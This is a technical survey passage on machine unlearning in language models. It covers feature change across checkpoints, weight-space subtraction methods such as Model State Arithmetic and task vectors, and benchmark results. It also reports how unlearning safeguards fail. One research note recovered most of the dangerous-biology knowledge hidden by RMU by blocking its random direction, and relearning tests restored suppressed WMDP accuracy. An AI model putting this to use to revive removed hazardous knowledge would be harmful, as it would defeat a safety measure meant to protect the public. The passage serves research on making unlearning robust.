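A crosscoder allows for rotation. It learns one dictionary for several checkpoints at once, but gives each feature a separate direction at each checkpoint. For a token *x*, the feature activations *f* depend on the activations *aₜ* of all the checkpoints *t* together, and the crosscoder then uses them to reconstruct each checkpoint separately:

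f(x) = σ(Σₜ Eₜ aₜ(x) + e)

âₜ(x) = Dₜ f(x) + dₜ

The matrices *Eₜ* and *Dₜ* and the constants *e* and *dₜ* are learned, and σ sets most of the feature activations to zero. Each column of *Dₜ* is one feature's direction at checkpoint *t*. Training penalises long columns, so a column shrinks towards zero at checkpoints where its feature is not needed. The column's length therefore measures how strongly the feature is present, and its angle to the same feature's column at another checkpoint measures how far the feature has rotated.

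### Which features form early and which last

In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) trained crosscoders on 32 checkpoints of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 6.9 billion weights. Some features for particular tokens were present before training began, because even a random network responds differently to different tokens. These features weakened sharply around step 128, recovered, and then slowly faded.

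Most other features began to form around step 1,000, after 0.7% of training. Directions also changed abruptly at this point, and a typical feature's new direction was nearly at right angles to its old one. Features rotated more slowly after that, and their final directions still clearly resembled those they had soon after step 1,000. Until about this step, the models had mainly learned how often single tokens and pairs of tokens occur, so a checkpoint from that period is a poor reference for almost anything the finished model does.

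Features that respond to the previous token mostly formed between steps 1,000 and 5,000. Those that depend on the wider context or respond to repeated patterns mostly formed between steps 10,000 and 100,000. More complex features tended to peak later, but the correlation was modest (0.31 in a sample of 100 features).

Once formed, most features lasted for more than 60% of the 32 checkpoints. This doesn't mean 60% of training time, because 20 of the checkpoints fell in the first 7% of training. A feature that formed at step 1,000 had to be present at nearly all of the 21 checkpoints from that step onwards to exceed 60%.

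A feature can persist while its importance for a task changes. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, studied how models with about a billion weights choose a verb that agrees with its subject. For each feature, they estimated how much the model's preference for the correct verb would fall if the feature were set to zero. They then divided the size of this effect at each checkpoint by the total across three checkpoints. The table gives some of these shares for a Pythia model.

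| What the feature responds to | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion tokens | 286 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word ending "-ists" | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| The noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The model first relied on particular words and word endings, and later on broader grammatical categories. Its accuracy passed 90% by 4 billion tokens and then stayed level, but features continued to gain and lose importance until the end of training. In BLOOM, a multilingual model, features shared by several languages gradually replaced features for single languages, again after accuracy had levelled off. The researchers labelled the features by hand and chose them for their effect on one kind of grammar, so features for facts may change differently.

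Neurons and attention heads also change roles after a skill has stabilised. Xu found, for example, that early and final induction circuits share only about a third of their heads. *Representational drift in a code model* (2026) cites a model with 7 billion weights in which the 1% of neurons that mattered most for a set of facts changed between checkpoints tens of thousands of steps apart. It also cites contrary evidence, including neurons that recur even in models trained from different seeds.

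Attention sinks, which are attention heads that attend mainly to the first token whatever the text contains, accumulate during training. Xu found that no head stopped being a sink once it had become one, and that the number of sinks in OLMo grew from 11 to 202. Most of this growth happened in less than 5% of the training run, between 117 and 264 billion tokens, when the share of heads that were sinks rose from 7% to 70%. Checkpoints this close together can therefore differ in where most of their heads attend.

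### Stability in the weights

Comparing weights raises a similar problem, because networks with very different weights can behave alike. A common test is to move in a straight line from one set of weights to the other, as Siddiqui and colleagues did with their unlearned image classifiers. If every network along the line performs about as well as the two at its ends, they have linear mode connectivity. The error barrier measures how far they fall short:

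barrier = highest error on the line − average error of the two endpoints

In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) used this test to find out when training commits a network to one region of weight space. They trained an image classifier for *k* steps, made two copies, and finished training each copy with the data in a different order. They counted the finished copies as connected if the barrier was below two percentage points.

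When the copies separated at the very start of training, all but the smallest network failed the test, and the error midway between them rose to the level of random guessing. This increase shrank when the copies separated later. It disappeared when they separated after 1.5% to 3% of training for two networks on a small image dataset, and after 16% to 20% for two networks on a much larger one. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) reports the same downward trend in another image classifier.

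These percentages do not apply directly to language models. They also concern two finished networks that share an early checkpoint, so they do not show whether that checkpoint is connected to either network.

The shared start matters, however. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) found no linear connectivity between transformers (the design behind most current language models) that had each trained on a large text collection from a different random start, even after trying many ways of matching up their attention heads. Subtracting a separately trained filtered model's weights from those of another model is therefore unlikely to give anything useful, though the filtered model may still be an excellent standard for ignorance.

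*Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer* (2025) tested whether the effects of fine-tuning transfer between checkpoints of an OLMo 2 language model with 7 billion weights. The researchers fine-tuned five checkpoints on the same mathematics examples, then added the weight changes from each one to the other checkpoints without further training. The table shows the effect on the last checkpoint, taken at the end of midtraining.

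| Weight change added to the last checkpoint | GSM8K score |
|---|---|
| None | 65.5% |
| From step 300,000 of pretraining | 19.6% |
| From step 600,000 of pretraining | 17.3% |
| From the end of pretraining (step 929,000) | 70.3% |
| From halfway through midtraining | 77.1% |
| The last checkpoint's own, from direct fine-tuning | 75.5% |

A fine-tuning change learned nearly two-thirds of the way through pretraining did severe damage when transferred, while one learned at the end helped. The two source checkpoints were similarly weak at mathematics before fine-tuning, scoring 19.4% and 24.4%, so missing mathematical knowledge probably doesn't explain the difference. The paper attributes it to distance in weight space and takes the successful transfers as a sign of linear connectivity. The scores are consistent with this explanation, but they don't measure a loss barrier.

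Further fine-tuning easily repaired the damage, raising the model's score from 19.6% to 78.6%. But a developer risks the same damage when applying a forget vector (the weight change from training a checkpoint on the forget set) to a much later model.

Barez and colleagues point out that a barrier between two models suggests that their internal mechanisms differ, but the mechanisms may differ even without one.

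### What a fitted map cannot recover

An affine map can undo a rotation or a stretch, but it cannot recover a distinction that is absent from the early activations. Suppose that a finished model distinguishes poisonous from edible mushrooms, and Spanish from Portuguese, while the early checkpoint does neither. If two passages produce the same early activations, any map must give them the same output. The output with the smallest squared error is the average of their later activations. More generally, for any map *g*, affine or not,

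E‖b − g(a)‖² ≥ E‖b − E[b | a]‖²

The right-hand side is how much the later activations vary among passages with the same activations at the early checkpoint. No map can reduce the error below this.

If unlearning trains a finished model to match the mapped activations, the averaging would make the model lose its ability to recognise poisonous mushrooms, as intended. It would also make the model confuse Spanish with Portuguese if the training text included both. The error from a missing distinction looks the same whether the distinction is dangerous or harmless. A later checkpoint would be missing fewer harmless distinctions, but it would probably also have learned more about poisons.

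Real activations complicate this because passages with different words rarely produce identical activations. The early checkpoint may represent "death cap" and "chanterelle" differently without any information about which is poisonous. If the text used to fit the map covers both mushrooms, the least-squares fit can link "death cap" to being poisonous, and the mapped activations would then contain knowledge that the checkpoint lacked.

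A map can also amplify knowledge that was only faintly present. Suppose that the finished model represents a poisonous mushroom as +1 and an edible one as −1, while the early checkpoint uses +0.1 and −0.1, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02. If the two kinds are equally common in the fitting text, least squares multiplies the early value by

0.1 / (0.1² + 0.02²) ≈ 9.6

This restores 96% of the finished model's signal. With noise of 0.1, it would restore only half. A test of the early checkpoint's answers might show no sign of this knowledge, but the mapped activations would contain it at nearly full strength.

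Leaving mushrooms and other poisons out of the fitting text reduces both problems. The map can still correct general changes in coordinates, but it has no direct examples of the unwanted distinction to learn or amplify. It may learn or amplify that distinction indirectly if the early checkpoint encodes poisons in the same direction as a harmless subject in the fitting text.

A high average score does not show whether any of this has happened. Knowledge of poisonous mushrooms might account for only 0.1% of a layer's variance, so a map could explain 99.9% and still miss it. SVCCA might discard the relevant direction in its first step, which removes the directions that explain the last 1% of the variance.

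The error is more informative when measured separately on new text about the unwanted subject and about harmless subjects that the model learned at around the same time. Suppose that the map explains 95% of the variance on general text, but 70% on toxicology and 71% on organic chemistry. This would suggest that the early checkpoint had learned about as little toxicology as organic chemistry, and using it as a target for both would probably damage the model's knowledge of chemistry as much as its knowledge of toxicology.

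## Can what a model learned after a checkpoint be subtracted from its weights?

A model's finished weights equal its starting weights plus every adjustment made in training. If a developer knew which part of that sum came from the forget set, subtracting it would remove the forget set's influence. That part is hard to isolate because each adjustment depends on the current weights, and so on every earlier adjustment. Methods that attempt the subtraction differ in what they save from training and how they estimate the forget set's share.

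### Storing every update, or only the starting point

Graves, Nagisetty and Ganesh (2020), in *Amnesiac Machine Learning*, proposed the most literal version. The developer records the weight change Δ from every batch, the group of examples that a model processes in one step, and keeps an index of which examples were in it. When a deletion request arrives, the developer subtracts the changes from all the batches *b* that contained the data:

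θ_new = θ − Σ Δ_b

The researchers tried this on image classifiers. An attack that predicts whether an image was in the training data identified 97% of the images to be deleted before the subtraction and none afterwards. Accuracy stayed close to its original level when they removed up to about 1% of the batches. It fell quickly when they removed more, but a little further training restored it.

Each recorded change is as large as the model. For the Pythia model with 12 billion weights, at two bytes per weight, recording the changes from all 143,000 training steps would take about 3.4 petabytes, compared with 3.7 terabytes for its 154 public checkpoints. A Pythia batch also contains about two million tokens, so subtracting a batch's change would erase what the model learned from a lot of unrelated text. The result would also differ from the retrained reference. As Graves and colleagues acknowledge,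 if a developer undoes the second of three batches, the change from the third still reflects weights that the second had altered.

Thudi, Deza and colleagues (2021), in *Unrolling SGD*, worked out how much this matters. SGD is stochastic gradient descent, the basic training procedure. Each step moves the weights *w* against the gradient *g*, the direction in which the error rises fastest, by an amount that depends on the learning rate η. Two steps, on examples x₀ and x₁, give

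w₁ = w₀ − η g(w₀, x₀)

w₂ = w₁ − η g(w₁, x₁) ≈ w₀ − η [g(w₀, x₀) + g(w₀, x₁)] + η² H₁ g(w₀, x₀)

where H₁ describes how the gradient for x₁ changes as the weights move. The terms in square brackets do not depend on the order of the examples. To forget x₀, the developer can add back η g(w₀, x₀), which requires only the starting weights and x₀ itself. The last term remains. It is the effect that x₀ had on what the model learned from x₁.

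The leftover appears in a one-weight model like the one Rosati and colleagues use. The weight starts at 0, and each step moves it a tenth of the way to the current example's label. An example with the label 1 moves it to 0.1, and a second example with the label 0 moves it back to 0.09. Subtracting the first update gives 0.09 − 0.1 = −0.01, but a model trained only on the second example would have stayed at 0.

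A long run has a huge number of such leftover terms. With one example per batch, computing all those that involve x₀ would cost at least as much as training again. Thudi and colleagues instead estimate their total size after *t* steps as

η² × (‖w_t − w₀‖ / t) × σ × (t² − t) / 2

where σ measures the average curvature of the error. For large *t*, this grows with the number of steps multiplied by the distance the weights have moved, so a short fine-tuning run is much easier to undo than a pretraining run. The team reduced the error by adding a penalty during training that kept the weights closer to their starting point. That only helps a developer who planned for deletion requests in advance.

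### Task vectors from the finished model

A later method needs no training history. In *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned a model on the behaviour they wanted to remove and called the resulting change in weights a task vector. They subtracted a multiple of that vector from the original model's weights. When they used a vector from fine-tuning on toxic comments, the share of toxic text that GPT-2 Large generated fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, and its predictions of ordinary text became only slightly worse. Subtracting task vectors also lowered an image model's average accuracy on eight unwanted tasks from 64.8% to 19.0%, while its accuracy on a general test fell by less than three percentage points.

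The toxicity result did not carry over to a larger model. *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (2025) found that plain task vectors could not effectively reduce toxicity in a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights without harming other abilities. The toxicity vector shared components with vectors for unrelated tasks, and removing those components first gave better results.

Using task vectors to subtract particular documents also relies on the doubtful assumption that training a model again on text it has already learned changes the weights the same way as the first time. If the model already predicts a document almost perfectly, there is little error left to correct, so the second change may reveal little about the first. Rezaei and colleagues suspect that a task vector made this way mixes the forget set's effect with other knowledge in the finished model.

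### Model State Arithmetic

Their own method, Model State Arithmetic, computes the vector at a clean checkpoint instead. Let θ₀ be the clean checkpoint and θ_D the finished model. The training in between can be divided into three parts:

θ_D = θ₀ + r + f + i

Here *r* is the change that the other data would have caused alone, *f* is the change that the forget set would have caused alone, and *i* is everything that arises because each altered how the model learned from the other. Retraining from the checkpoint without the forget set would give θ₀ + r, so the developer needs to subtract f + i. Neither is known, but the developer can train a copy of θ₀ on the forget set, which gives θ₁, and use the forget vector θ₁ − θ₀ as an estimate:

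θ_unlearned = θ_D − α (θ₁ − θ₀)

The number α scales the subtraction. If the developer has some of the retain set, another copy of the checkpoint can be trained on a sample of it to give θ₂, and part of that change added back:

θ_unlearned = θ_D − α (θ₁ − θ₀) + β (θ₂ − θ₀)

The retain vector probably helps because any fine-tuning teaches some of the same things, such as the format of the questions, and subtracting the forget vector alone removes those too. The researchers usually limit the retain sample to the size of the forget set, so the compute needed depends on how much the developer wants to delete rather than on the length of the original run.

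The following invented example has three weights. Suppose that the forget vector is (0.4, 0.1, −0.2) and the retain vector is (0.2, 0.1, 0).

| Model | Weights | Distance from the retrained reference |
|---|---|---|
| Clean checkpoint | (1.0, 2.0, 0.5) | 1.08 |
| Retrained reference | (1.8, 1.6, 1.1) | 0 |
| Finished model | (2.1, 1.6, 0.9) | 0.36 |
| Unlearned, α = 0.75 | (1.8, 1.525, 1.05) | 0.09 |
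| Unlearned, α = 1 | (1.7, 1.5, 1.1) | 0.14 |
| Unlearned, α = 1.5 | (1.5, 1.45, 1.2) | 0.35 |
| Unlearned, α = 1 and β = 0.5 | (1.8, 1.55, 1.1) | 0.05 |

Subtracting too much overshoots the reference and leaves the model almost as far from it as before. In practice, a developer has no retrained reference to calculate these distances from, so they have to choose α and β using test scores.

One value of α for all the weights may also be too crude. Cai, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Per-parameter Task Arithmetic for Unlearning in Large Language Models*, took the forget vector from a model that had trained on neither the forget set nor the retain set. They looked at the 30 weights that the subtraction raised most, and found that most of these changes would make the model worse on the retain set. Their method multiplies each weight's subtraction by

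|g_f| / (|g_f| + |g_r|)

where g_f and g_r are that weight's gradients on the forget set and the retain set. A weight with gradients of 0.9 and 0.1 receives 90% of its subtraction, and one with the reverse receives 10%. They report that this consistently improved on plain subtraction.

### Tests on invented authors

The first benchmark, TOFU, has 20 question-answer pairs about each of 200 fictional authors. Rezaei and colleagues fine-tuned models on the full set and then tried to remove what the models had learned about 20 of the authors. Their main model was an OLMo 2 with 7 billion weights, pretrained on about 4 trillion tokens. They computed forget vectors at the checkpoint immediately before the TOFU training and at four earlier ones.

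They compared the results with those of several existing methods. One combines ordinary training on the retain set with gradient ascent, which lowers the probability of the forget-set answers without limit and often badly damages a model when used alone. Negative preference optimization (NPO) instead weakens the downward push as the probability falls. Let *r* be the current probability of an answer divided by its probability before unlearning. NPO's formula implies that NPO multiplies the push on each answer by 2rᵝ / (1 + rᵝ), where β here is a setting of NPO. With β = 1, the multiplier is 1 at the start and about 0.02 once the answer is a hundred times less likely. RMU scrambles the activations on unwanted text and penalises changes to the activations on other text.

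To score each response, the researchers asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, whether the response most resembled the true answer, the retrained reference's answer or one of a set of wrong answers. A person checked 200 of these judgements and agreed with 96%.

| Model | Did not give the true answer | Agreed with the retrained reference | Kept knowledge of other authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished model | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.94 |
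| Retrained reference | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Checkpoint at 500 billion tokens | 0.78 | 0.31 | 0.64 |
| Checkpoint at 2,207 billion | 0.76 | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| Checkpoint at 3,691 billion | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.85 |
| Checkpoint at 3,859 billion | 0.82 | 0.45 | 0.83 |
| Checkpoint just before TOFU | 0.84 | 0.42 | 0.82 |
| Task vector from the finished model | 0.53 | 0.26 | 0.82 |
| NPO | 0.71 | 0.30 | 0.76 |
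| RMU | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.94 |

RMU was best at hiding the true answers and at preserving the rest. It rarely agreed with the reference because the model treated with RMU often refused to answer, whereas a model that was never trained on data about an author tends to make up an answer. Rezaei and colleagues point out that a refusal can reveal that someone asked for the data to be deleted. But for a developer who only wants to withhold information, RMU did better in this test.

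Checkpoints from the last few hundred billion tokens worked about equally well. With roughly 340 test questions, each agreement score has a standard error of nearly 0.03, so the difference between 0.42 and 0.45 means little. The checkpoint at 500 billion tokens did no better than NPO on agreement and lost more knowledge of the other authors, but the subtraction did not lower the model's score on general facts. *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer* reports much worse damage from moving a mathematics fine-tuning change from an early OLMo 2 checkpoint to a late one. The TOFU vector is probably smaller than that change, because it comes from a few hundred short answers.

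The best score, 0.45, is well below the reference's 0.99. Some of that gap is unavoidable, because two models that know nothing about an author may invent different answers. All the methods may also score lower in practice, because the researchers tuned α, β and the other methods' settings partly on agreement with the retrained reference, which a developer would not have.

The clearest comparison with task vectors comes from a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion weights. Both kinds of vector stopped about 80% of the true answers, but the vector from the finished model reduced knowledge of the other authors to 0.51, while the vector from the preceding checkpoint left it at 0.91. In a smaller test, where a model with a billion weights had to forget only two authors, task vectors and NPO both agreed with the reference slightly more often than Model State Arithmetic did.

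### Tests on misinformation and books

RESTOR, the second benchmark, trains a model on false statements about well-known people and things, then tests whether unlearning brings back what the model knew before. The misinformation lowered the Llama model's accuracy on 1,051 questions from 64.80% to 44.31%. Subtracting a forget vector computed from the checkpoint just before this training raised accuracy to 63.95%, while no other method got above 49.19%.

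That near-complete recovery was almost guaranteed, because the model had learned only the forget set since the checkpoint. The finished model is therefore θ₀ plus the forget vector, apart from random variation in training. Subtracting the vector with α = 1 returns the checkpoint, which is also the reference. A developer in this position could have used the checkpoint instead.

Results from earlier checkpoints are more informative, because the models learned other things between those checkpoints and the misinformation training. Using the Llama model from before instruction training raised accuracy to 59.40%, recovering about three-quarters of the loss. For OLMo 2, the misinformation had lowered accuracy from 49.76% to 37.60%. Using the checkpoint at 500 billion tokens raised it to 45.67%, and using the one at 3,859 billion raised it to 47.64%. Rezaei and colleagues suggest that early checkpoints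 work well here because training on falsehoods changes the weights in a distinctive direction.

For MUSE-Books, the researchers trained OLMo 2 on 29 books and then removed four. The membership score in the table measures how well an attack recognises the four books as training data. The leakage score compares the unlearned model with the reference. It is negative if traces of the books remain and positive if unlearning has gone too far.

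| Model | Membership score | Leakage score | Knowledge of the other books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished model | 1.00 | −100 | 0.62 |
| Retrained reference | 0.45 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Checkpoint at 500 billion tokens | 0.14 | 56 | 0.51 |
| Checkpoint at 2,207 billion | 0.04 | 74 | 0.45 |
| Checkpoint at 3,691 billion | 0.30 | 28 | 0.63 |
| Checkpoint at 3,859 billion | 0.23 | 23 | 0.59 |
| Checkpoint just before the books | 0.37 | 15 | 0.65 |
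| NPO | 1.00 | −100 | 0.62 |
| RMU | 0.55 | −18 | 0.64 |

Rezaei and colleagues count any membership score below the reference's as full success. But a score of 0.04 means the model treats the deleted books as less familiar than books it was never trained on, which could also reveal which books were deleted. The two most distant checkpoints caused the most over-correction and the most damage to knowledge of the other books. The tuning may have contributed, because it rewarded lower membership scores even below the reference's level.

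The researchers acknowledge that the books may also have been in the pretraining data. They left out the results on questions about the four deleted books because the finished model and the reference answered them about equally well. On this benchmark, therefore, even perfect document-level unlearning would not have made the model ignorant of the books' contents.

### Only checkpoints from before the first exposure worked well

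Developers often repeat training data, so Rezaei and colleagues also trained a small Llama model on TOFU, then on about 20 million tokens of web text, then on TOFU again. They computed a forget vector at each stage.

| Checkpoint used | Did not give the true answer | Agreed with the retrained reference | Kept knowledge of other authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before instruction training | 0.75 | 0.37 | 0.91 |
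| Just before the first TOFU training | 0.76 | 0.38 | 0.89 |
| After the first TOFU training | 0.67 | 0.31 | 0.71 |
| After the web text | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.89 |
| Finished model | 0.67 | 0.30 | 0.81 |

The differences are moderate on these measures but very large on TOFU's statistical test of similarity to the reference. That test gave 0.37 and 0.64 for the two clean checkpoints and less than 0.0001 for the other three, although the researchers warn that it is highly sensitive. Shuffled pretraining data usually contains some text on any common topic almost from the start, so a developer may have no usable checkpoint from before the model first saw the topic.

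Other unlearning methods gained little from clean checkpoints. The researchers applied five of them to an early checkpoint, recorded the change in weights, and added a multiple of it to the finished model. Most results got worse. With NPO at the earliest checkpoint, agreement with the reference rose from 0.25 to 0.29, but knowledge of the other authors fell from 0.92 to 0.53. This is probably because these methods undo what a model has learned, and the checkpoint had not yet learned anything about the authors.

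### From a few documents to a topic spread through pretraining

All of these tests removed small sets of documents that the researchers had added after pretraining. The researchers varied the distance between the checkpoint and the forget set by up to 3.5 trillion tokens, but the finished model was never more than about 20 million tokens past the forget set. The clean checkpoints still worked well in a version of the web-text experiment with one round of TOFU. But in a real pretraining run, hundreds of billions of tokens may follow a document, and the interactions that Thudi and colleagues describe would have far longer to build up.

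Pretrained knowledge may also be harder to remove. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) applied NPO to two models that process both images and text, and knowledge from fine-tuning collapsed much faster than knowledge from pretraining. Good results on recently added facts are therefore weak evidence that a method can remove dangerous biology knowledge.

How the training data presents a fact also affects how hard the fact is to remove. In *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2026) trained models on invented facts, in either one wording or three, then tried to remove some of them with gradient ascent and task vectors. Facts were harder to remove if the model had learned them in several wordings, or in passages that also contained facts to be kept. Both are normal for a topic that appears across the web. These experiments also used fine-tuning,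 and the researchers leave pretraining to future work.

Rezaei and colleagues also don't report a relearning test, and nobody appears to have published one for Model State Arithmetic since. Their membership scores no longer identify the books as training data for the unlearned model, but they don't measure whether further training would bring the knowledge back. This is worth testing because the subtraction moves the weights only about as far as a short fine-tuning run does, and among the image classifiers that Siddiqui and colleagues tested, those whose weights had moved least recovered the forgotten knowledge most fully.

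Recent relearning tests of other methods show why this matters. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), a Llama model treated with RMU regained 27 percentage points of accuracy on WMDP questions. A single test would not be enough, however, because the result can depend on the optimizer. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) found that with one optimizer no model recovered anything, and that with another every model became useless, including one trained only on the retain set.

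A forget vector is an estimate, and in experiments it has worked best for small, recent additions. These results don't support the stronger claim by Soheil Feizi, who led the work on Model State Arithmetic, that checkpoints let researchers "identify exactly how specific data points altered the AI's behavior" (Maryland Today, *UMD Team Develops Precise ‘Undo Button’ for AI Memory*).

### Why the order of training matters

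*On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (Yu, He et al., 2025) examines methods that use only gradients on the forget set and no information about the order of training. It proves that if two models learned the same data in different orders, such a method cannot in general make both match the same retrained reference.

Their proof concerns linear regression with more weights than the data can determine. Two models train on datasets A and B in opposite orders, so their weights differ slightly, by Δ₀. Gradient ascent then tries to remove a forget set of *k* examples with inputs *X*. After *t* steps, the difference is

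Δ_t = (I + M)ᵗ Δ₀, where M = (2η / k) XᵀX

and I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. Gradient ascent increases the error on each example, and the larger the error already is, the faster it grows. Any initial difference that affects predictions on the forget set therefore grows exponentially. If it grows by 10% per step, a difference of 0.01 exceeds 1 after 50 steps. Eventually the two models are too far apart for both to be close to the reference.

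Gradient ascent also ruins a model if it continues long enough, so the practical question is whether training order matters within a few steps. The team fine-tuned five Llama and Qwen models, with about 1 to 14 billion weights, on four datasets covering instructions, the TOFU authors, mathematics and refusals of unsafe requests. They put the refusals first, second, third or last, kept the other three datasets in the same order, and then tried to unlearn the refusals. All four versions of a model would have the same retrained reference, because removing the refusals leaves the same three datasets in the same order.

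The versions diverged within a few steps. In the 8-billion-weight Llama model, one pass of gradient ascent lowered the log probability of refusals by 14.9 when the model had learned them first, but by only 2.9 when it had learned them last. The most recently learned data was the slowest to unlearn in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method. For the two largest models, the effect of unlearning on GSM8K accuracy varied by more than 20 points depending on the training order.

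The order of training also affected what the models forgot. In a smaller experiment, the researchers taught a model two wordings of the same unsafe answer, along with a refusal, in six orders, and then had it unlearn one of the wordings. Only that wording became less likely in four of the orders, and both wordings did in the other two.

Rezaei and colleagues cite the finding that recent data is slow to unlearn as evidence that their benchmarks, which add the forget set last, are the hardest case. But that finding is about methods that work on the finished model, and it may not apply to Model State Arithmetic. This method depends on how well a vector from the checkpoint matches the forget set's remaining influence, and later training could make that match worse.

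### Does using the training history avoid the problem?

The theorem does not apply to Model State Arithmetic, because the clean checkpoint is part of the training history and the optional retain vector uses data outside the forget set. This does not guarantee that the method works.

The one-weight model shows what the checkpoint adds. Suppose one run trains on the example labeled 1 first and then on 50 examples labeled 0, while another run trains on the same examples with the one labeled 1 last. The retrained reference is 0 for both runs. The forget vector, computed from the starting weight, is 0.1.

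| | Example learned first | Example learned last |
|---|---|---|
| Finished weight | 0.0005 | 0.1 |
| After 1 step of gradient ascent | −0.099 | 0.01 |
| After 10 steps of gradient ascent | −1.59 | −1.33 |
| After subtracting the forget vector, α = 1 | −0.0995 | 0 |

Gradient ascent increases the difference between the two runs from about 0.1 to 0.26 in ten steps. Subtracting the same vector from both leaves the difference unchanged. The subtraction is correct for the run where the example came last, but it over-corrects badly for the run where the example came first, because later training had already erased nearly all of the example's influence. That run needs an α of about 0.005.

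The developer could learn from a log of the data order that the example came first, but not how much of its influence remained. In a large model, the remaining influence could differ from one weight to another, so no single α would be right. The developer could try several values and choose the one with the best test scores, as Rezaei and colleagues do, but would then depend on those tests to detect any remaining knowledge.

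## Can a finished model be trained to imitate its own earlier ignorance?

Model State Arithmetic uses an old checkpoint to calculate a change in the finished model's weights. Checkpoint activation transfer, a method in EleutherAI's *unlearn* collection, instead trains the finished model further until its activations on the unwanted topic resemble those of an old checkpoint. The teacher (the model being imitated) is therefore an earlier version of the student (the model in training).

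EleutherAI has published a short description of the method but apparently no results, and no paper on it seems to exist. The evidence comes from related methods, and much of it is discouraging.

### How checkpoint activation transfer works

The developer first tests the saved checkpoints on the unwanted topic and picks the latest one that does little better than guessing. A later checkpoint shares more of the finished model's harmless knowledge, so training the finished model to imitate it should do less damage. But a checkpoint can score near chance and still have some knowledge of the topic, which the finished model may then keep.

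The developer then runs the same text through the checkpoint and the finished model and fits an affine map from one set of activations to the other. The map corrects for changes in how the model encodes information. EleutherAI has also experimented with a map based on SVCCA.

Finally, the developer trains a copy of the finished model on the forget set, with the checkpoint and the map held fixed. For a text *x* and a layer ℓ, let *a*_ℓ be the checkpoint's activations, *b*_ℓ those of the original finished model, and *h*_ℓ those of the copy in training. If the map at that layer is *W*_ℓ *a*_ℓ + *c*_ℓ, a plausible loss is

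λ_F × (average over forget set) Σ_ℓ ‖h_ℓ − (W_ℓ a_ℓ + c_ℓ)‖² + λ_R × (average over retain set) Σ_ℓ ‖h_ℓ − b_ℓ‖²

The numbers λ_F and λ_R set the balance between forgetting and retaining. This formula is a reconstruction, because EleutherAI specifies only the squared error against the mapped activations, not a retain term or the layers involved. Some retain term seems likely, because the collection's commands for other algorithms take separate weights for removing and retaining.

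Suppose a layer has two activations, and a sentence about a toxin produces (3, 2) in the finished model. The 3 indicates that the sentence is about chemistry, and the 2 reflects knowledge of how the toxin works. The same sentence produces (0.1, 1.5) in the early checkpoint. The map turns (x, y) into (2y, x), so the target is (3, 0.1). Training has to shrink the second activation but can leave the first alone, so the model would still treat the sentence as chemistry.

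### Why the target is not random

RMU also trains on activations, but its target contains no information about what an ignorant model would do. Before training, the developer draws a random direction *u* of length 1 and chooses a multiplier *c*. At one chosen layer, the loss is

‖h − c × u‖² on the forget set, plus ‖h − b‖² on the retain set

With *c* = 80 and *u* = (−0.6, 0.8), the target for the toxin sentence would be (−48, 64). No ordinary text produces activations like these, so the later layers cannot use them.

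*Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, a research note from 2024, examined what RMU does to a model with 7 billion weights. When asked about dangerous biology, the treated model produced fragments and blank lines. Its activations were close to the original model's in the early layers but differed sharply at the layer RMU had targeted. The researchers estimated the random direction and prevented the model from using it. The model then wrote coherently again and regained about 71% of the score it had lost on WMDP biology questions and 45% of what it had lost on the cybersecurity questions.

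Much of the knowledge was therefore still there. The researchers suspect the rest was harder to recover because RMU had redirected some neurons that used to carry it, but a preliminary check was inconclusive.

A target taken from an early checkpoint should leave the model coherent, since the checkpoint could already process ordinary language. EleutherAI's main reason for using activations, though, is that many unlearning methods train only on the model's output. Changing the last few layers may be enough to satisfy a loss on the output, so earlier layers could keep knowledge that the later ones no longer use. A target at each layer would penalise this.

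The same collection contains two other methods for training the inner layers. Tuned lens unlearning fits a map from each layer's activations to a prediction of the next token, then trains every layer to make that prediction worse or more uncertain. Rewritten activation transfer runs the finished model on inaccurate rewrites of the forget texts and uses the resulting activations as targets. This method needs no checkpoint or map between models, but someone has to produce the rewrites, and the model's activations on a false statement may still reflect its knowledge of the true one.

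### A perfect teacher was not enough

In an older method called Bad Teacher, a model learns to imitate an ignorant teacher, a network with random weights, on the forget set. *RULER* (2026) tried a version of this on a small network for tabular data, and the result passed the paper's output-level tests. Such tests reveal little about what remains in the weights. In *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026), image classifiers treated with Bad Teacher scored between 0% and 18% on the class they were meant to forget, but between 70% and 98% after a relearning test.

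A random network is a crude teacher because it has learned nothing. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) used the best possible teacher, a retrained reference model, which was feasible because the models were small.

In the language experiment, a model with 100 million weights trained on 2 billion tokens, half English and half Korean. Korean was the unwanted skill, so the retrained reference had the same design but trained only on a billion tokens of English. In the arithmetic experiment, a model with 300 million weights learned all four operations, while its reference learned only addition and subtraction.

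The researchers then trained two students to imitate each reference. One student started as the model with the unwanted skill, and the other started with random weights. Both trained on text from the wanted and the unwanted domains, and the loss was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the teacher's probability *p* for each possible next token with the student's probability *q*:

KL = Σ p × log(p / q)

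This measure is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. It fell close to zero for both students, so their outputs nearly matched the teacher's.

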